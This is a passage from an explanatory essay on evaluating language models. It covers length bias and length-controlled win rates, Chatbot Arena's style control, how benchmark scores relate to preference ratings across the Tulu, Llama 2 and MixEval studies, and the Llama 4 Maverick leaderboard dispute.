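Suppose M + D is −0.5 for some prompt, and the model's longer answer adds 0.9. The regression then predicts a logistic(0.4), or 60%, chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

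After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for shorter or longer answers. The ranking of models also came closer to Chatbot Arena's, with the Spearman correlation over 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

Arena's voters also have some preference for long answers, and the votes used here still reflect it. Correcting for length could therefore have worsened the match, but it apparently improved it, which suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than the voters did.

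Some models' results changed a lot:

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 2 | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| Contextual KTO Mistral | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Guanaco 7B | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Guanaco 13B | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Before the correction, the open model in the third row had more than twice GPT-4's win rate, and its answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, GPT-4 was slightly ahead.

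The last three rows are relevant to the 2023 experiments. Alpaca was trained on short responses, and Guanaco on the much longer ones in OASST1. Guanaco 7B had a slightly higher win rate than Alpaca 7B before the correction, but Alpaca's was twice as high as Guanaco's afterwards. Length may also explain some of OASST1's large lead over Alpaca in the QLoRA ratings. However, these win rates are very low and measure how often each model beat GPT-4 Turbo, so they're weak evidence of how the two would do against each other.

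The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on its length instructions.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

Researchers can correct people's votes in a similar way. Chatbot Arena ranks language models with the Bradley–Terry model, which, like Elo, predicts each result from the difference between two ratings. It uses the ratings that best fit all the votes.

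LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to this regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(R_A − R_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄).

R is a model's rating, and each d is the difference between the two answers in length, number of headers, amount of bold text or number of lists. Each β measures how much the corresponding feature sways voters in general. The program estimates the ratings and the β values together. Leaving out the style terms gives the predicted result for two answers with the same length and layout, much as setting L to zero does for AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval, however, estimates a separate length effect for every model, while the style effects here are the same for all models.

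LMSYS began the post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed after the correction, and LMSYS concluded that style strongly affected the votes. Others have since adopted the method for their rankings. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, formatting and how long an answer took to load.

Neither correction is an experiment, so if models that know more also write longer answers, a regression may count some of the effect of their knowledge as an effect of length. Arena, as the site's operator is now called, warns of a similar problem with a later version that controls for how positive an answer sounds, since positive answers might also be better.

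### Templated models have no corrected score

It would be useful to know how much of the gap between FLAN v2's and ShareGPT's win rates in the Tulu study would remain after correcting for length. The published tables in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* include models trained on chat data, such as Guanaco, but none trained on templated data. Feuer and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model tuned on almost 1.9 million FLAN examples, but they published only its benchmark scores. LMSYS's post was mainly about commercial chatbots.

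Running the correction on FLAN v2's answers might still not settle the question. To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs prompts on which the model's answers were about as long as the baseline's. A model that nearly always replies with a phrase would have few such prompts, mostly ones for which a phrase is enough. Its predicted win rate for long cover letters would therefore be extrapolated from short factual answers.

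One experiment in the length-control paper suggests how large this problem could be. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the minority that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, close to FLAN v2's 3.2% in the Tulu study. The correction raised it to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Adding a penalty to keep the regression from relying too heavily on length reduced the figure to 12.2%. A corrected score for FLAN v2 would probably also depend a good deal on the strength of that penalty.

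Nobody has shown how much of the gap between templated and chat-trained models came from length. The best evidence that length wasn't the only cause comes from the 2022 studies, where the models that raters preferred had also trained on fairly short responses.

### Is length a bias or a quality?

Much of FLAN v2's poor rating may have been deserved, because people can reasonably prefer a longer answer to a short, correct one. Suppose someone writes, "My sister has just lost her job and won't talk to anyone. How can I help?" and a model replies, "Listen to her." The advice is sound, but most people would prefer three paragraphs on what to say, what to avoid and when to worry, so a judge who marks the reply down is doing the job properly.

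Some evidence suggests that raters wanted more information, not just more words. When Wu and Aji asked experts to judge helpfulness alone, the experts rated correct 100-word answers at 1208 and correct 50-word answers at 979. These experts had been the best of the judges at penalizing errors, so their preference for detail is hard to dismiss as carelessness. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

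GPT-4 also rarely favored crude padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and lengthened them by adding a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. This result is somewhat reassuring for the 2023 experiments, most of which used GPT-4, although subtler padding might have worked more often.

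However, a preference for detail becomes a bias when the detail is false, and crowdworkers chose long answers with major errors over short correct ones. A model can also get higher ratings by writing more than the user needs. The right length depends on the request, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that for many requests it isn't defined. The paper proposes stating a length limit in the prompt, so that an overlong answer counts as a failure to follow instructions.

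The length-control formula can't resolve the argument because it removes the whole effect of length. If an answer is longer because it contains two more useful steps, setting L to zero removes some of the credit for those steps along with any credit for padding. The corrected win rate estimates how a model might do at equal length, so it can't show how useful the answers were at their actual length.

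To separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding, researchers could make two new versions of each answer from a chat-trained model. One would keep every fact and step but cut the pleasantries and repetition. The other would replace half of the useful steps with filler, keeping the length the same. Researchers could also pad a templated model's short answers with filler to that length. If judges rated the trimmed answers about as highly as the originals and rated both sets of answers with added filler lower, they would be rewarding content. If the padded short answers did nearly as well as the originals, judges would be rewarding length itself.

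The judges in such a test should include people who have a reference answer and enough time to tell accurate detail from invented detail. An even better test would replace the judges with people who have the problem in question, give them each version, and record how many fix their bread, their code or their letter to the landlord. None of the main 2023 comparisons measured anything like that.

Some of what people value might not fit on a checklist. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of human preference can be checked or put into words. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, law, journalism and fiction, along with real outcomes such as prizes, acceptances and votes.

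For each outcome, the researchers built three kinds of predictor. The first used only measurements that a program can make, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria that can be written down for a model to apply, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third was a model trained on the full texts, which could also learn patterns that nobody had named. They define the verifiability gap as how much worse the first predictor performs than the second, and the articulability gap as how much worse the second performs than the third.

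Both gaps appeared in every field. Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The gaps tended to occur where work was novel, surprising or clearly written.

The full-text model could have been picking up irrelevant cues instead of quality, as a judge might reward length. Spangher and colleagues searched for such cues, removed those they found, and estimated how much any undiscovered criteria might add. They do not claim that what remains is tacit knowledge.

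The dataset has no chatbot conversations, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a request for comfort or a wedding speech is closer to creative writing than to a coding problem, and open-ended requests like these make up much of the prompt sets behind the 2023 win rates. For such requests, the answer people prefer may be better even if no program can check that it is.

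## When the two measurements agree

Benchmark scores and preference ratings often put models in nearly the same order. Some comparisons give correlations above 0.9, but across the twelve datasets in the Tulu study, the correlation between the benchmark mean and the win rate was only 0.28. These results are compatible because they come from different sets of models. When models differ mainly in size, the larger ones tend to do better on both measures, but the two measures are much less likely to agree on models that share a base model and differ in their tuning.

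### Four sizes of Tulu

Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA at four sizes on their human+GPT mixture, so only the base model changed.

| Model | Benchmark mean | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 7B | 36.2 | 48.6% |
| Tulu 13B | 42.9 | 56.5% |
| Tulu 30B | 52.5 | 62.3% |
| Tulu 65B | 55.7 | 61.8% |

These scores have a correlation of 0.96. They rank the models in the same order except for the two largest, whose win rates differ by half a point, or about four of the 805 prompts.

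A larger base model stores more facts and can write a more useful reply, so it's not surprising that both scores rise. The four models were also trained on the same responses, so they presumably answer in a similar style, and the judge has to choose between them on something other than style.

Tuning data also affects the win rate far more than model size does, while size affects the benchmark mean somewhat more. Across the four sizes of Tulu, the benchmark mean varies by almost 20 points and the win rate by less than 14. Across twelve LLaMA 13B models tuned on different datasets, the benchmark mean varies by 15 points and the win rate by 67. LLaMA 13B tuned on ShareGPT had a win rate of 70.5%, well above Tulu 65B's, although its benchmark mean was 19 points lower. With FLAN v2, a larger base model barely changed the win rate, which was 3.1% at 7B and 3.2% at 13B.

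### Llama 2 Chat and 2,104 annotators

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) is the largest human study of this question. It tested four versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat-tuned model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

In all, 2,104 paid annotators compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale. Averaging the ratings by topic gave 55 human scores for each model, which the researchers compared with 160 benchmark scores.

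Most of the correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings were strongly positive. MMLU's questions on nutrition and sociology were among the best predictors of the human ratings, along with HellaSwag and Natural Questions. But human ratings for safety, and for prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose, and ratings for language assistance and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can be "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences".

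The study has many ratings but only four models, so each of its 8,800 correlations is calculated from only four data points. If two sets of four scores are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and a tenth of them will be above 0.8. Chance can't explain why most of the correlations were positive, but model size can, because any benchmark score that rises with size will correlate with any human rating that does the same, even if the two have nothing else in common.

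Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for human ratings that correlated with none of the benchmarks, and found none. With 160 benchmarks and only four models, random scores would probably give the same result, because about 16 benchmarks would correlate beyond ±0.9 with any given rating by chance.

They then broke the table of correlations into its independent components and found exactly three, which they describe as "three underlying dimensions" of performance. The number comes from the design. Calculating a correlation begins by subtracting the average from each set of scores, so the four models' deviations on any test must add up to zero. Once three of the deviations are known, the fourth is fixed. Each benchmark and each human rating is therefore a point in a space of at most three dimensions, and so

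C = Z Hᵀ has rank at most 3.

C is the 160 × 55 table of correlations, and Z and H hold the standardized benchmark scores and human ratings, with one column for each of the four models. Random numbers for four models would also produce three components, and with ten models the same analysis could have found up to nine.

The last experiment used benchmark scores to predict human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a linear regression to three of the models, predicted the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this, leaving out each model in turn. The predictions were mostly close. But a regression with about 150 inputs can fit any three models perfectly, so its success with the fourth mainly shows that the four models follow a smooth trend. Model size alone might have predicted the ratings about as well. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from these predictions because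 the sample is small.

The results are still useful to a developer who is scaling up a fixed recipe and wants an inexpensive sign that users will like the larger model. They can't help with choosing between two tuning datasets, because Schaeffer and colleagues picked the Llama 2 family for how little its members varied apart from size. That choice excluded differences in tuning data like the one between FLAN v2 and ShareGPT.

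### Three ways of tuning Llama 2

The Tulu 2 paper by Ivison and colleagues lets us compare Llama 2 Chat with models that other people tuned from the same base models. Each cell below gives the mean score on the five main benchmarks, followed by the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Tuning | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 43.2 / 73.9% | 50.6 / 78.9% | 66.2 / 86.6% |
| Tulu 2 with preference training | 43.0 / 85.1% | 48.6 / 89.5% | 62.0 / 95.1% |
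| Llama 2 Chat | 26.2 / 87.3% | 33.5 / 91.4% | 53.1 / 94.5% |

Along each row, where only model size changes, the correlation between the two measures is at least 0.94. Across all nine models, it is 0.18.

In the 7B and 13B columns, the models' order by win rate is the exact reverse of their order by benchmark mean. The most extreme case is Llama 2 Chat 7B, which has a slightly higher win rate than Tulu 2 70B (87.3% to 86.6%) but a benchmark mean 40 points lower.

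Some of that 40-point gap probably reflects the form of the answers. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored only 9.0 on GSM8K, below both the 7B version's 12.0 and the untuned 13B model's 25.0. Meta's tuning seems unlikely to have removed that much arithmetic ability. More likely, the scoring program often failed to find the answer. Still, Llama 2 Chat's benchmark mean is eight or nine points below the untuned model's at every size, even though GPT-4 rated its answers highly.

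The preference training in the second row used direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated. It raised the win rate by 8 to 11 points at each size. The benchmark mean barely changed at 7B but fell by two points at 13B and four at 70B. Almost all of that loss came from TyDi QA, where the 70B model's score dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Without TyDi QA, the 70B model's mean fell by less than a point and the 13B model's rose slightly.

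Ivison and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their ability in other languages, because both rounds of tuning used mostly English data. Longer answers are another possible cause, as with ShareGPT training. Preference training made the average AlpacaEval answer 15% longer at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B, while TyDi QA scores fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points respectively. Three model sizes are too few to settle the matter, but the losses were larger where answers grew more, as we would expect if the models also became wordier on short questions.

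Longer answers may explain part of why GPT-4 favored models with preference training, but they can't explain why it favored larger models given the same tuning. Without preference training, the 70B model's answers were 19% shorter on average than the 7B model's, yet its win rate was almost 13 points higher. With preference training, answers were nearly the same length at all three sizes, but the win rate still rose by 10 points as model size increased.

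GPT-4 was used in both training and testing, which makes the gains from preference training harder to interpret. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post by one of the Tulu 2 researchers, says this could count as "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". It also reports that the 70B model's win rate rose by about five points in the first pass through the preference data, four in the second and very little in the third.

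The preference-trained 70B model did less well when people judged it than when GPT-4 did. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, it scored 95.1%, ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 91.2%. After LMSYS added it to Chatbot Arena, where people vote, Ivison and colleagues reported that it had the same rating as an early version of GPT-3.5 and was the best open model there. Their paper gives no Arena rating for the model before preference training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

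### Benchmark questions that resemble real requests

If benchmark scores and user ratings disagree partly because benchmark questions differ from what users ask, choosing different questions should bring the two closer. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tried this using only existing questions.

They began by collecting requests that people had typed on the web. They used Vicuna 33B to find about 20,000 likely requests in a large web archive, had GPT-4 correct the labels, and trained Vicuna on the result. They then used the retrained model to find two million requests. They matched each request they sampled to the most similar question in a pool of existing benchmarks, including MMLU, TriviaQA, DROP and GSM8K, by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. For instance, a web user's question about the height of a mountain might be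 matched to a trivia question about another mountain, which comes with an answer key.

The team built a set of 4,000 questions and drew a harder set of 1,000 from it. They used GPT-3.5 to identify which option a model had chosen or to judge whether its answer was right, which avoids some of the errors that fixed rules make when answers vary in format.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for the harder set. Single benchmarks had lower correlations, such as 0.78 for GSM8K, 0.50 for the competition problems in MATH, and 0.37 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Matching questions to individual requests also made a difference, since the correlation was much lower when Ni and colleagues took the same number of questions from each benchmark as MixEval has but picked them at random.

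The very high correlations also depend on the wide range of models tested. The published results run from MPT-7B-Chat, a small chatbot (Arena rating 927), to GPT-4o (1287), and almost any reasonable test would separate those two. Among the thirteen models with Arena ratings that scored between 40 and 51 on the harder set, the rank correlation is only about 0.57, though it rises to 0.78 without Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same MixEval score, 79.7, but Haiku's Arena rating was 76 points higher, so voters would be expected to prefer it about 61% of the time.

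All the models in this comparison are chat models, unlike LLaMA tuned only on FLAN v2, which could do well on MixEval's short questions and still give Arena voters much shorter answers than they wanted. MixEval's correlation with Arena therefore shows that well-chosen benchmark questions can predict preferences among models already tuned for chat.

Ni and colleagues go further and suggest that pretraining may affect people's preferences more than later tuning does. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.95 between the MixEval scores of base models and those of their chat versions. The correlation shows that tuning seldom changes the order of models on MixEval, but since both sets of scores come from a benchmark, it doesn't show how much tuning changes what people prefer.

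### Benchmark questions weighted to match preferences

Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, kept the existing questions but let some count for more than others. Their method learns the weights from pairs of models for which the preferred one is known. Each model i gets a score

sᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … ,

where xᵢ₁ is its result on question 1 and w₁ is the weight of that question. For each pair in which model i should rank above model j, training tries to reduce the loss

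log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred model is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. In the second case, training shifts weight towards questions on which the preferred model did better.

The researchers used results from 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and a harder version of MMLU. They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table gives rank correlations with the target preferences for models of at least 70 billion parameters. The reward models ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA supplied those preferences.

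| Benchmark score | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Honesty (DPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equal | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Best single task of 52 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Learned weights | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The learned weights did far better than equal weights and clearly better than the best single task for three of the four targets, but no better than the best single task for the fourth. The method also needs data from about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, though 20 models could be enough if someone knew in advance which 20 to choose.

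The top row is the most relevant to the comparison between size and tuning. Among very large models, an ordinary benchmark average barely predicted which ones the reward models preferred. When the test included models down to 30 billion parameters, the average's correlation with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 to 0.33. This fits the Llama 2 results, where the two measures agreed less when size did not vary.

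However, the reward models, not people, scored these models' answers to the prompts in IFEval, a test built around instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Reward models can share the weaknesses of other automatic judges, including a bias toward longer answers. The study shows that benchmark results can be used to predict a reward model's ranking, but votes from real users would be needed to show that the same weights predict users' rankings.

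### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. In launch text that the programmer Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put it in second place. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the Maverick they could download seemed worse than models ranked below it.

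Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena was a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators of Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head results and added the released version to the site. By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

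Thirty places is a large difference for two versions of the same model, although The Decoder points out that neighbouring models often had very similar ratings. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th on benchmarks among the 101 models the group was tracking at the time. These reports show that a company could raise a model's Arena ranking considerably by tuning it for the site's voters, but they don't give benchmark scores for the chat version, so it's unclear whether the customization made it less accurate.

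### The Leaderboard Illusion

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena leading up to the Llama 4 release. They argue that a few large companies could test many versions in secret and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

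Picking the best of several ratings exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical, because each rating includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the team submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The uncertainty on each rating was about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference.

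The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 from testing 20. A simple calculation suggests that luck alone would add less. Given the uncertainty in the scores, the best of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about 21 points too high, raising its expected share of wins against an equal model from 50% to 53%. Companies can gain more when the versions really differ. Two candidate versions of Cohere's 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

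LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company may test several versions before release, and that the selection bias soon disappears as new votes come in. LMArena promised to state the rule more clearly and to mark which models it had retired. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if such testing helps companies tune models to the preferences of millions of people, that is "a positive thing".

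The operators are right that if a copy gets a high rating by luck and stays on the site, new votes will bring the rating back down. But new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to what voters like, and the operators don't think votes should remove it. Whether such tuning is good for users depends on how often voters notice mistakes, and the dispute over private testing doesn't settle that question.

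Singh and colleagues ran a small training test, which is the part of their study closest to the 2023 experiments. They tuned the same 7B base model three times, for the same number of steps, and varied the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard questions.

| Share of data from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
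|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Changing the tuning data again produced a large gain in preference and none on a benchmark, two years after the QLoRA and Tulu studies and with a newer base model and judge.

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a risk of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of Arena's prompts without becoming better in general. This has some support, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But the experiment doesn't separate overfitting from a broader improvement in conversation. The Arena data may simply have contained better answers to open-ended requests than the data it replaced, which would hardly affect MMLU scores. Comparing the three models on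 requests from people who had never used Arena would help to tell which explanation is right. If the gain almost disappeared, the model had mostly overfitted to Arena, whereas if it held up, the training had improved something that MMLU doesn't measure.
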